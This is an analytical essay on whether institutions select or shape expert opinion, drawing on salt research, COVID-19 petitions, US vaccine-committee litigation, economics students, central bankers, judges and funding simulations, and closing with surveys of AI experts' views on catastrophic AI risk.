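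Neal is right that a map of citations can't show which side has the better evidence, and Trinquart and colleagues explicitly declined to take sides. But Neal's case for salt reduction rests partly on how many institutions support it. He cites the WHO and the governments and learned societies of almost every country that has taken a position. Those bodies may have consulted the same experts and read the same reviews, in which case they represent far fewer independent judgments than their number suggests. Neal discloses that he chairs the Australian division of World Action on Salt and Health, which campaigns for salt reduction.

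Neal blames the food industry for prolonging the dispute. Another scientist refused to comment, calling the paper "rubbish" because, he claimed, the food or salt industry funds most papers against salt reduction. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, quotes this refusal in *Salt and the assault of opinion on evidence*. Trinquart and colleagues did not analyse funding, so their results can't test the claim. Classifying the 269 reports by their authors' industry ties, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking, could test it.

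Ioannidis thinks that loyalty to a theory can bias research more than money does, but his figures are only about money. Among analyses of antidepressant trials, only 1 of the 55 with industry authors expressed caveats about the drugs, compared with half of those without industry involvement. In Columbia Mailman School of Public Health's *Science on Salt Is Polarized, Study Finds*, Galea similarly says that researchers pay attention to financial bias but seldom to the effect of long-held beliefs.

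In a third commentary, Martin O'Donnell and colleagues called the evidence for cutting salt intake from moderate to low inconclusive. According to Ioannidis, they also proposed keeping everyone who had ever expressed an opinion on salt off guideline panels, and he asks whether anyone would be left. He would prefer large, long-term randomized trials, which leave researchers less room to reach the answer they expect. Even those might not end the argument, since some scientists kept citing early claims about the benefits of beta-carotene as if trials had not refuted them.

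### Two petitions about COVID-19

In the autumn of 2020, two groups of scientists published opposing strategies for the COVID-19 pandemic and collected signatures for them. The Great Barrington Declaration proposed focusing protection on people at high risk. It held that populations would eventually reach herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that the virus stops spreading easily, and it was much more critical of lockdowns than the rival strategy. The John Snow Memorandum questioned whether anyone could protect vulnerable people while the virus spread among everyone else, and called it unethical to aim for herd immunity through infection. *The Lancet* published the memorandum under a title that began "Scientific consensus on the COVID-19 pandemic".

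Opponents of the declaration often called it a fringe view. Ioannidis (2022) tested this in *Citation impact and social media visibility of Great Barrington and John Snow* by comparing the two groups of original signatories. He counted scientists as highly cited if they were in about the top 2% of their field, over their career or in 2019. The last row of the table is a count from his list of the highly cited signatories and their fields.

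| | Great Barrington | John Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Original signatories | 47 | 34 |
| Highly cited | 21 (45%) | 15 (44%) |
| Had a personal Twitter account, April 2021 | 19 | 34 |
| Median Twitter followers | 0 | 31,600 |
| More than 50,000 followers | 3 | 10 |
| Highly cited, and mainly in epidemiology, microbiology, virology or public health | 3 of 21 | 10 of 15 |

Ioannidis concludes that the declaration was not a fringe view, and that the memorandum may have seemed dominant because it had much greater reach on Twitter. The table supports the claim that prominent scientists signed both documents, but it doesn't support his suggestion that the declaration may have been the more common view among the most cited scientists, because the organizers of each document chose the original signatories. Random samples of 30 from the longer lists contained five highly cited scientists for the declaration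 and three for the memorandum, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Citation counts also reflect standing in any field, including those unrelated to epidemics. The declaration's highly cited signatories included a philosopher, a climate researcher and a biophysicist, while most of the memorandum's worked in fields close to infectious disease. The declaration's signatories still had relevant expertise. Ioannidis points out that they included paediatricians and statisticians, and a decision about lockdowns requires knowledge of their side effects as well as of the virus. But equal shares of highly cited scientists are not evidence that specialists in epidemics supported the two documents equally.

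He also calculated each signatory's "Kardashian index", a measure of whether a scientist has more Twitter followers than their citations would predict:

index = followers / (43.3 × *C*^0.32)

*C* is the scientist's total number of citations, and the article that introduced the index treated any value above 5 as excessive. For the 13 signatories with more than 50,000 followers, Ioannidis reports values from 363 to 2,569. These are too high, because they fit the formula only if *C* is the scientist's h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Michael Levitt, for example, had 86,900 followers, 40,731 citations and an h-index of 106, so his index should be 67 instead of 451. The corrected values range from about 64 to 521, which is still far above 5, though Ioannidis acknowledges that Twitter had grown a great deal since the index appeared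 in 2014. The mistake doesn't affect his counts of citations or followers.

He also did not measure what anyone thought the consensus was, so the link between Twitter and the perceived consensus is a plausible guess. Follower counts can also result from prominence gained elsewhere. Rochelle Walensky, who signed the memorandum, became head of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in January 2021, and her following grew from 90,000 in April to 345,800 in November.

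Ioannidis had signed neither document and disclosed friends and collaborators on both sides, as well as a general scepticism about scientific petitions. But he had questioned lockdowns early in the pandemic and had studied infections in California with Jay Bhattacharya, one of the declaration's three authors. His sympathies show in places, as when he suggests that the memorandum's leaders may have had more conflicts of interest than the declaration's. The memorandum's leaders had published a long list of disclosures, while the declaration's had denied having any conflicts, so this comparison makes people look more compromised the more they disclose.

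### What a list of signatures can show

By November 2021 the declaration's website claimed 15,019 signatures from medical and public health scientists, and the memorandum's listed 4,200 names. If these had been votes, the declaration would have won by more than three to one. But the number of signatures depends on more than the number of supporters:

signatures = experts × share who agree × share of those who sign

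Suppose there are a million relevant experts. If 20% agree with one petition and 7.5% of them sign it, it gets 15,000 signatures. If the other 80% agree with a rival petition but only 0.5% of them sign it, it gets 4,000. The less popular view then has almost four times as many signatures. If supporters of both had been equally likely to sign, the declaration's lead would have reflected a majority. Nobody knows the actual signing rates, so the totals can't show which view had more support.

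In April 2021, the declaration's website gave names and affiliations for only 443 of the scientists who signed it, so outsiders could not check the rest. Petitions also leave out people who agree with parts of both documents, and Ioannidis notes that the most influential scientists mostly signed neither.

A long list of verified names can show that a view has more than a handful of qualified supporters, which helps rebut a claim that no serious scientist holds it.

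### A new vaccine committee

Official vaccine advice in the United States split. Since 1964 the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a panel of outside experts, has advised the government on who should receive which vaccines. Its votes also determine which vaccines most private health plans must cover free of charge.

In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who had criticised vaccines for decades, replaced all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee, calling it a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas". Christensen, Howard and McPhillips (2026) note in *US judge blocks Kennedy's efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* that the old members had disclosed their conflicts of interest in detail, and that many of the new ones had expressed anti-vaccine views. Kennedy's complaint raises a reasonable question, since the views of industry scientists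 in toxicology differ from those of their colleagues elsewhere. But a financial tie doesn't show that a member would have voted differently without it.

The new committee weakened the recommendations for COVID-19 vaccines and for vaccinating newborns against hepatitis B. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it routinely recommended for children, without a committee vote. Government lawyers argued that the committee was "purely advisory" and that the old schedule had been "a high outlier in the international community". In December, President Trump had ordered a review of the difference between the US schedule and those of other countries.

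The American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 67,000 members, kept publishing its own vaccine schedule. About 30 states, including the District of Columbia in the count, said they would follow the academy instead of the CDC, according to Mediafax's *Modificările programului de vaccinare din SUA au fost blocate de instanță*. California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue joint vaccine advice, and the University of Minnesota's Vaccine Integrity Project began publishing its own reviews of the evidence.

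Parents could now get one recommendation from the CDC and another from their child's doctor. Some of the CDC's own staff may have disagreed with the new advice. A newsletter post that strongly supports the academy's lawsuit, Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*, complains that CDC scientists could not present their own data at the new committee's meetings.

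### The court cases

The academy and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members, all the votes the new committee had taken, and the January schedule. He found that the government had probably broken the law by changing the schedule without the committee, failing to explain the change adequately, and appointing a committee that was not "fairly balanced". The balance requirement comes from the same law that the Energy Department broke with its climate panel.

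The two panels failed in different ways. The climate panel's members were qualified but all came from one side. In the vaccine case, Murphy focused on qualifications, writing that "even under the most generous reading, only six" of the 15 advisers had meaningful experience in vaccines. Retsef Levi, one of Kennedy's appointees, replied in The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* that the judge was not qualified to assess them. But a judge can establish whether someone has worked on vaccines much more easily than whether a panel reflects the range of expert opinion.

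Robert Malone, another suspended appointee, and Jill Glasspool Malone defend the replacement in *ACIP Goes Back to Court*. They point out that the Biden administration dismissed and replaced the members of two scientific panels at the Environmental Protection Agency in 2021, and that a court rejected the challenge to that decision. These precedents show that replacing a whole panel is neither unusual nor necessarily illegal, but they don't refute Murphy's finding about the new members' expertise.

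The government appealed only the suspension of the 13 members, not the rulings on the schedule and the votes. At a hearing on 6 October, the appeal judges doubted whether Murphy had the power to suspend them. Chief Judge David Barron said it was "hard to know precisely what harm this relief was designed to address", as Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (2026) reports. Judge William Kayatta asked whether the academy would still be injured if the disputed committee met and adopted exactly the advice the academy wanted. Its lawyer said yes, because the committee would still be unbalanced, according to Malone and Glasspool Malone's *The ACIP Case Gets Stranger*.

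The court had not ruled by the end of October, when the government invited nominations for new members. Kennedy had still not appointed any by early December, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*. The committee had not met for a year. Government lawyers say any new appointments would lead straight back to court, while experts who spoke to *The Guardian* said nothing stops Kennedy from making them properly.

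A group of states has brought a similar case against the government. Children's Health Defense, a group critical of vaccines that Kennedy used to lead, has sued the academy, accusing it of defrauding the public about vaccine safety. Its news site, *The Defender*, points out in *Lawyers for RFK Jr. Ask Court to Allow CDC Vaccine Advisers* that the academy receives money from vaccine manufacturers, so each side accuses the other of bias. In August Trump ordered a separate government task force to recommend ways to make childhood vaccines safer, including splitting the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine into three. The task force missed its 8 November deadline, according to The Defender's *HHS Misses Deadline for Task Force Report on Safer Childhood Vaccines*.

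### Trust in the CDC and trust in vaccines

Public trust in the CDC fell sharply in the first year of these changes. The table shows the share of American adults in Harvard polls who said they trusted the agency's health recommendations, as reported in HealthDay's *Trust In CDC Plummets Under Trump Administration, New Poll Shows* (2026).

| | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 77% | 50% |
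| Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| Independents | 77% | 47% |
| Republicans | 63% | 67% |

We can't attribute the whole fall to the vaccine committee. The government also cut health programmes and research during the same period, and trust in state health departments fell from 80% to 66% even though Kennedy doesn't run them. The party figures suggest that many people judge the CDC partly by who controls it.

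Trust in some vaccines held up much better. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 82% of adults in October 2026 were confident that the MMR vaccine is safe for children, compared with 81% in January. Jill Erzen reports these figures in *29% of MAHA Parents Say MMR Vaccine Risks Outweigh Benefits*, published in *The Defender*. KFF also found that about half of parents believe it is healthier to space vaccines out, though there is no strong evidence for this. Confidence in COVID-19 vaccines during pregnancy fell from 53% in 2022 to 39%, but that comparison begins three years before Kennedy took office, so he may not be responsible for all of the decline.

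People seem to have turned to other experts rather than rejected all of them. In a University of Pennsylvania survey described in SSRS's *A new poll shows who Americans trust over the CDC*, Americans were more likely to accept vaccine advice from the academy than from the CDC. None of these polls measured how many children missed a vaccination or what people thought most vaccine experts believe. Losing trust in the CDC may even have given some people a more accurate idea of expert opinion, if they stopped treating the agency's advice as a summary of it.

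The frozen committee has also affected access to vaccines. Regulators approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna in August 2026, but insurers don't have to cover it without a committee recommendation. If the committee doesn't recommend it by the end of the year, insurers may not have to cover it until January 2029, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*. In some states, pharmacists can't give a vaccine that the committee hasn't recommended.

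### Who was likely to misjudge the consensus?

The split over salt could mislead the experts themselves. A researcher who finds papers by following references will see her own side's work more often than the other side's. If she then turns to a systematic review for a neutral summary, the review may leave out most of the studies her opponents rely on. Reviewers from both sides could reduce this problem by agreeing on inclusion rules before they know which studies will qualify.

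Scientists who signed the COVID-19 petitions knew that another camp existed, because the two lists were public and the argument was loud. But nobody could tell from the lists how large each camp was. A short survey of a random sample of epidemiologists and other relevant specialists, with room for intermediate answers, would have given a better estimate than any number of extra signatures.

Better information about expert opinion would have done less to resolve the vaccine dispute. Murphy's ruling didn't depend on a survey, and the CDC could change its schedule regardless of what most specialists believed. In a state that lets pharmacists give only the vaccines the committee recommends, a pharmacist can't give a new shot until the committee votes to recommend it, even if every vaccine expert she knows agrees about it.

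## Do institutions attract experts who already agree, or change them after they arrive?

Industry toxicologists see less danger in chemicals than academic ones, and central bank economists report larger effects of QE than academics do. In both cases researchers compared people who had already started work, so they couldn't tell whether the institutions had recruited people who already agreed or had changed people's views after they arrived.

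One way to find out is to ask people what they believe when they arrive. In the invented example below, researchers ask every recruit at two institutions, North and South, how likely it is that a certain risk is high. Five years later, they ask the same question of the recruits who are still there. The figures are averages.

| | North | South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recruits, on arrival | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
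| Those who stayed, on arrival | 75% | 48% | 27 points |
| Those who stayed, five years later | 80% | 40% | 40 points |

The recruits differed by 20 points when they arrived, so applications and hiring account for half of the final gap. Departures add 7 points, because the people who left North were less worried than their colleagues and the people who left South were more worried. The remaining 13 points come from people who changed their minds after they arrived.

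Even those 13 points may not all come from influence, because the recruits may also differ in a hidden trait, such as a cautious temperament, of the kind Shalizi and Thomas warn about.

Researchers can reduce the problem by following people who change employers. If a toxicologist becomes less worried about a chemical soon after she leaves a university for a manufacturer, that is better evidence of influence than the opinion of a colleague who has always worked in industry. But she may have moved because her views were already changing, so researchers also need to know what she thought in the years before she moved. Toxicologists in the American, Canadian and British surveys were each questioned only once, so the results can't show whether scientists' views change when they move between a university and a company.

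The best way to separate selection from influence would be to assign recruits to North or South by lottery. Both groups would then start with similar beliefs and temperaments, so influence would be the likely cause of any large gap that opened later. Employers don't hire by lottery, but some real situations come close, such as a course with too few places or an exam with a strict pass mark.

### Are economics students different before their first lecture?

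In experiments, economics students often behave more selfishly than other students. They may learn this from textbooks in which everyone maximises their own gain, or selfish people may be more likely to choose economics.

Frey and Meier (2005), in *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, tested both explanations at the University of Zurich. Every semester the university asked students whether they wanted to give 7 francs to a fund for needy students and 5 francs to a fund for foreign students. Across 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students, economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

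After controlling for age, gender and other characteristics, Frey and Meier estimated that economics students were about 3 percentage points less likely to give than other students. The gap was already there when students first decided whether to give, before they had attended any economics lectures.

Frey and Meier found no sign that studying economics reduced giving when they compared each student's decisions only with that same student's decisions at other times. Economics students were less generous than other students, and the gap was 6.9 points wider in the main stage of the degree, which starts after about two years. But many students fail the exam that admits them to the main stage, so those who reach it may differ from the beginners.

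The initial gap came almost entirely from future business students, who at Zurich take the same basic course as future economists. During that course, 61% of those who later chose business gave to at least one fund, compared with 73% of those who later chose economics.

Giving to a student fund is not the same as holding an opinion about markets. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, measured both generosity and policy opinions among 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst. Some were taking intermediate microeconomics and others were taking nutrition. All of them completed the survey at the start of the semester and again at the end, which allowed a comparison called difference-in-differences:

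effect = change among economics students − change among nutrition students

For example, if approval of markets rose over the semester from 60 to 64 points among the economics students and from 40 to 43 among the nutrition students, the estimated effect would be 4 − 3 = 1 point. The economics students would have had 20 points of their final 21-point lead when the semester began.

In *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, Girardi (2024) found that economics students began with a far more favourable opinion of markets than the comparison group, and were slightly further to the right and slightly less generous. Both groups then changed by about the same amount. The one possible exception was that economics students became less opposed to a statement favouring very strict limits on immigration, a result Girardi considers inconclusive.

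Students usually take an introductory economics course before an intermediate one, so earlier teaching may have caused part of the initial difference. One semester is also a short time to change someone's politics.

Studies of whole degrees have found more influence. Fischer, Kauder and colleagues (2016) separated self-selection from learning across eight fields of study. By graduation, economics students were about 6.2 percentage points more likely to agree with free-market positions than in their first year. If that change built up evenly over six semesters, it would be about one point per semester, which is too small for a survey of 207 people to detect, so both results could be correct.

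Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, also found an effect on generosity. They followed more than 900 business and economics students, who became less concerned for others over time relative to a comparison group. Younger students changed more.

In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) estimated that selection and training matter about equally. They had 218 students in Berlin play games that involved dividing money between themselves and strangers. First-term business students were roughly twice as likely as first-term social work students to leave the stranger nothing, and final-term business students were almost three times as likely. However, the first-term and final-term students were different people, so some of the apparent effect of training could be due to students dropping out.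 Social work students are also an unusually generous comparison group.

A 2021 study by Chen and others, described by Petersen and colleagues, comes closest to assigning students to subjects at random. It used cut-offs in China's college admission system, where students who narrowly qualify for a subject should be much like those who narrowly miss it. The economics students behaved no differently from the others in similar games.

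Students who choose business or economics clearly differ from other students at the start. There is mixed evidence that their courses make them less generous, and somewhat stronger evidence that a full economics degree makes students more favourable to markets.

### What central bankers bring with them

Experts join institutions much later in life than students do, and their opinions may already be firm. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates in the United States, is one place to check this. "Hawks" on the committee worry more about inflation and tend to want higher interest rates, while "doves" worry more about unemployment.

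In *The making of hawks and doves*, Malmendier, Nagel and Yan (2021) calculated what inflation each member of the Federal Open Market Committee since 1951 would expect if they learned only from the inflation they had lived through. These forecasts helped predict how members voted, how hawkish their speeches sounded and what inflation they projected.

An early draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does lifetime experience influence FOMC votes?* (2016) reported that when the forecast based on a member's experience was one standard deviation higher, the member was about a third more likely to cast a hawkish dissenting vote and about a third less likely to cast a dovish one. Dissent is uncommon, so the change in an average vote is small. If a member would otherwise cast a hawkish dissent at 3% of meetings, an increase of a third would raise that to 4%.

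People don't choose when they are born, so this evidence avoids one of the usual problems with selection. Age alone doesn't explain the result either, because older people have not always lived through higher average inflation. In the 1980s, for example, older members could remember the falling prices of the 1930s, which their younger colleagues had never experienced.

The study can't show how much of a gap between institutions comes from selection and how much from influence, because everyone in it sat on the same committee. But it does show that meeting together and receiving the same staff forecasts didn't erase the differences members brought to the committee.

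Education also seems to matter. In *Perceived FOMC*, Bordo and Istrefi (2023) found that FOMC members were more likely to be hawks if they had graduated from a university linked to the Chicago school of economics, which is generally sceptical of government intervention. Doves were more likely to have attended strongly Keynesian universities, where economists put more faith in government action against recessions, and to have been born when unemployment was high.

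Presidents can use such differences when they choose members of the Fed's Board of Governors, who also sit on the committee. In *The making of the Federal Open Market Committee*, Bordo and Istrefi report that observers saw most nominees of Democratic presidents as doves, but saw both hawks and doves among the nominees of Republican presidents. Members rarely seem to switch sides. An earlier version of the paper (2018) reports that newspapers portrayed about 70% of members as consistent hawks or consistent doves.

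All this evidence fits selection better than influence, but the measure is flawed. Istrefi classified 130 members from American newspaper reports, which covered their education and political supporters as well as their writings and speeches, according to Banque de France, where she works as an economist. If a newspaper called someone a hawk partly because he had studied at Chicago, the link between Chicago and hawks is partly built into the measure. Newspapers may also keep using an old label after a member's opinions change.

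A link between experts' views and their education does not show that the teaching changed them. A student might have chosen Chicago because they already trusted markets. Some students at Amherst likewise approved of markets before the semester began.

### Judges who took an economics course

The best evidence of influence on experienced professionals comes from American judges. In 1976, Henry Manne, a leader of the movement to apply economics to law, started a two-week economics course for federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations funded much of it, and the organisers paid for the judges to stay at a beachside hotel. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended.

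Republican appointees were slightly more likely to attend the course, so comparing judges who attended with judges who never did would mix the course's influence with differences in who chose to go. *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024) therefore leaves out the judges who never attended. It compares how each judge's decisions changed after the course with changes among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years.

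This works if the year a judge attended had little to do with how their opinions were already changing. For about a decade the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers accepted judges in the order they applied, so some had to wait for a later session. Courts also assign cases largely at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should have faced a similar mix of cases.

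After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and voted against federal labour and environmental agencies 16 to 17 percentage points more often. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to send convicted defendants to prison.

The increase in prison sentences was about 8 points for crimes other than drug offences, and 4 points, which was not statistically significant, for drug offences. The difference fits what the judges heard in class, since their teachers included Milton Friedman, who argued for legalising drugs. A general shift to the right would explain it less well.

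The result for agency votes is less secure. Judges had begun to vote against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended the course, so some may have signed up because they were already changing their minds. When Ash and colleagues allowed for a separate trend for each judge, the earlier increase disappeared and the increase after the course remained, but they still could not rule out this kind of selection. Judges' use of economic language and their prison sentences did not show the same early change.

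The design can also measure only short-run effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too. It can't show how judges who never wanted to attend would have responded. And the course may have worked partly through new contacts rather than economic arguments. The organisers kept sending the judges material and invitations, and Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers.

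Even so, the judges were senior professionals with jobs for life, and Manne did not employ them, so they had less reason to please him than a central bank economist has to please her managers. If a two-week course could change their decisions, several years in an institution could plausibly change an expert's. But an ordinary workplace may be less persuasive per day than a course that well-known economists designed to teach a way of thinking.

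Some judges may also have ruled differently because they had learned something true about the costs of regulation, so the change in their decisions doesn't prove bias.

### How drug companies changed a field without changing its researchers

An institution can shift what a field publishes without persuading anybody. Holman and Bruner illustrate this with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Irregular heartbeats set off most heart attacks, so cardiologists hoped that drugs that made the heartbeat regular would save lives.

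Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this idea in 1979, warned that the drugs might make some patients worse. Researchers around him limited treatment to high-risk patients and judged the drugs by how many patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic, and judged the drugs by whether they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Their method took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

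Drug companies chose to fund researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They also organised a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths was "unreasonably expensive". Researchers who disagreed could attend, but the organisers did not invite them to speak.

Winkle later found that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began to test them more rigorously. The companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, and the methods he recommended in 1986 were much the same as the ones he had used in 1978, before he worked with the industry. Researchers with similar views published a great deal, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. Their method became standard, even for researchers who took no money from the industry.

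In 1989 a large randomized trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in the trial, so they were apparently willing to find out that they were wrong.

Tobacco companies also looked for scientists who already agreed with them, but there is evidence that they influenced what some of those scientists wrote. The heart researchers may have been influenced too, perhaps without knowing it. To show that selection alone would be enough, Holman and Bruner built a simulation in which money can't affect anyone's judgement.

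The simulation has 20 researchers who compare a drug with no treatment. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it. The model then works as follows:

1. Each researcher repeatedly tests whichever option they believe is better, and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
2. Each researcher has a slightly different method, which can make either option look better or worse than it is.
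3. The industry pays for extra tests by researchers whose methods make the drug look good enough.
4. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of someone already in the field.

Newcomers are more likely to learn from productive researchers:

chance of copying a researcher = that researcher's tests / all the remaining researchers' tests

If the 19 remaining researchers each run 75 tests per round, a newcomer has a 1 in 19 chance (about 5%) of copying any particular one. If the industry pays one of them to run another 100, the chance of copying that researcher rises to 175 / 1,525, or about 11%. The funding therefore adds favourable results now and leads to more of them later, because more newcomers copy the funded researcher.

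Even modest industry funding made the simulated field less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding made it less likely still. Funding did not have this effect when everyone used the same method, because the industry had no different methods to choose between.

Public funding could make the problem worse. When a public agency funded the most productive researchers, it often rewarded those whom the industry had made productive. The agency did much better if it ignored industry-funded work when judging applicants. Real agencies might find that policy hard to defend to a scientist who had done nothing wrong.

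The simulated researchers take one another's results at face value and never test the methods. Real cardiologists eventually did so in the 1989 trial, so the model may exaggerate how long a field would remain mistaken. But doctors had already prescribed the drugs widely by then.

### A funder who pays for two more studies

Selective funding can quickly change a count of studies, as a simpler, invented example shows. One hundred researchers each run one study a year on a chemical that is harmful. Fifty use a sensitive method that detects the harm 80% of the time, and fifty use a weaker method that detects it 30% of the time. After the first year, a funder pays for two extra studies from each researcher who found no harm. The table shows the expected results.

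| | Sensitive method | Weaker method | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies in the first year | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Found harm | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Found no harm | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Extra studies the funder pays for | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Studies in the second year | 70 | 120 | 190 |
| Found harm | 56 | 36 | 92 |

The share of studies that find harm falls from 55% in the first year to 48% (92 of 190) in the second, although nobody has changed method or cheated.

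The funder doesn't need to understand the methods. Most researchers who found no harm used the weaker method, so paying for more work from them was enough. A funder who could identify the methods would do better by paying for two extra studies from each of the 50 researchers with the weaker method. There would then be 200 studies in the second year, of which 40 + 45 = 85, or 42.5%, would find harm.

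At this stage a reader could correct for this by averaging each researcher's results and then giving every researcher equal weight, which would return the expected share of studies finding harm to 55%. But this correction stops working if newcomers learn from the busiest researchers, as they do in Holman and Bruner's model. In the second year, 120 of the 190 studies use the weaker method, so about 63% of newcomers would learn it. Once newcomers had replaced everyone in those proportions, only 48% of studies would find harm, even if the funder had stopped paying and each researcher ran one study a year.

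### When it helps to keep researchers apart

Separate groups of researchers can also help a field reach the truth. Holman and Bruner adapted their simulation from the work of the philosopher Kevin Zollman. In his models, communities whose members share results with only a few others can be more likely to settle on the right answer than communities in which everyone shares everything, though they take longer.

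The reason is that early results can be misleading. Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, a new one cures 60%, and several hospitals are trying the new one. The first hospital to report has treated ten patients. There is about a 17% chance that, through bad luck, it cured four or fewer. If every hospital hears about such a poor result at once, they may all go back to the old treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If only two neighbouring hospitals hear about it, the others carry on and may discover that the new treatment is better.

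This advantage depends on the early evidence being weak. If the first hospital had treated 100 patients, the chance of curing fewer than half would be below 2%. Everyone could then safely learn the result at once, and patients would get the better treatment sooner.

The separation also has to be temporary, because a field gains nothing if its members never agree on the better option. That is why Zollman called his 2010 paper *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. He found that strong initial beliefs could also keep simulated researchers testing different options long enough. But when he combined strong beliefs with limited communication, the researchers could stay divided indefinitely. Institutions would run the same risk if they recruited committed people and their staff seldom read other institutions' work.

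Zollman's original model assumes that a treatment has the same chance of success whoever tests it. Holman and Bruner dropped this assumption by giving researchers different methods. The more those methods varied, the less reliable the field became, even without industry money. This pattern broadly held whether the researchers communicated widely or only with a few colleagues. Limited communication can protect a field from an unlucky early result, but it can't correct for a method that measures the wrong thing. Cardiologists working in complete isolation would still have approved the heart drugs if they had all measured heartbeats rather than deaths.

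## How far do these cases resemble AI safety organizations?

People who study or argue about the dangers of AI also work in separate institutions. The table lists six kinds, with examples.

| Kind of organization | Examples | Main work | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams inside AI companies | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Making the company's own models safer | Investors and customers |
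| Independent evaluators | METR, Apollo Research | Testing models for dangerous abilities | Donations and some fees |
| Non-profit research groups | Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Redwood Research | Studying how people could lose control of AI | Donations |
| Advocacy groups | Encode AI, PauseAI | Campaigning for laws and treaties | Donations |
| Government institutes | UK AI Security Institute | Testing models and advising ministers | Taxes |
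| Academic labs | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | Publishing research and training researchers | Universities and grants |

The kinds overlap, and MIRI, for instance, campaigns as well as doing research.

Public statements suggest that these organizations hold very different views of AI risk. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of MIRI says that if humanity builds AI far smarter than people with its current methods, "it would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few organizations controlling AI. But one prominent scientist's views are a poor guide to an employer's. Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist at Meta AI, signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI could advance beyond our ability to understand or control it.

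### Seven safety researchers and fourteen people in industry

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 AI experts. The 111 who took part rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four of the statements.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
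| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differ from everyone else on the first statement by at least 1.7 points, which is probably too much to be chance. Academics and industry differ by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. The survey therefore doesn't clearly show the gap between universities and industry that appeared among toxicologists.

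The averages come from very few people. Every average for safety researchers is a multiple of 1/7 (1.57 is 11/7, rounded), and every average for industry is a multiple of 1/14, so about seven safety researchers and 14 people in industry must have answered. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship, which also paid for the survey. If they learned about AI risk from the same people, their effective sample size was below seven.

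Field also grouped people by type of job, so a safety researcher at Anthropic and one at MIRI would be in the same category. Even a much larger survey that grouped people this way could not show whether beliefs differ between the two organizations.

Field suggests that many sceptics simply don't know the research on AI safety. Among participants who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about how to supervise it, so their beliefs could be the reason they know the term.

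One part of the survey randomly assigned each participant one of four passages to read, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. Opinions hardly changed, whichever passage people read. Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It is also weak evidence of how several years among worried colleagues would affect someone's opinions.

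An older survey, from May 2021, did ask people where they worked. A MIRI employee sent it to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and four other groups. Only 44 replied, and only 27 named an employer. Five named MIRI and none named DeepMind. Respondents estimated the chance that the future would be drastically worse because AI systems didn't do what their operators intended, and their answers ranged from 2% or less to at least 96%.

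Five answers say little about an organization's average opinion when its employees disagree widely. Suppose five randomly chosen employees of a large organization put the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 80%. Their average is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval for the whole organization's average runs from about 18% to 82%. People who choose whether to reply are also not a random sample, and the interval doesn't account for the error this adds.

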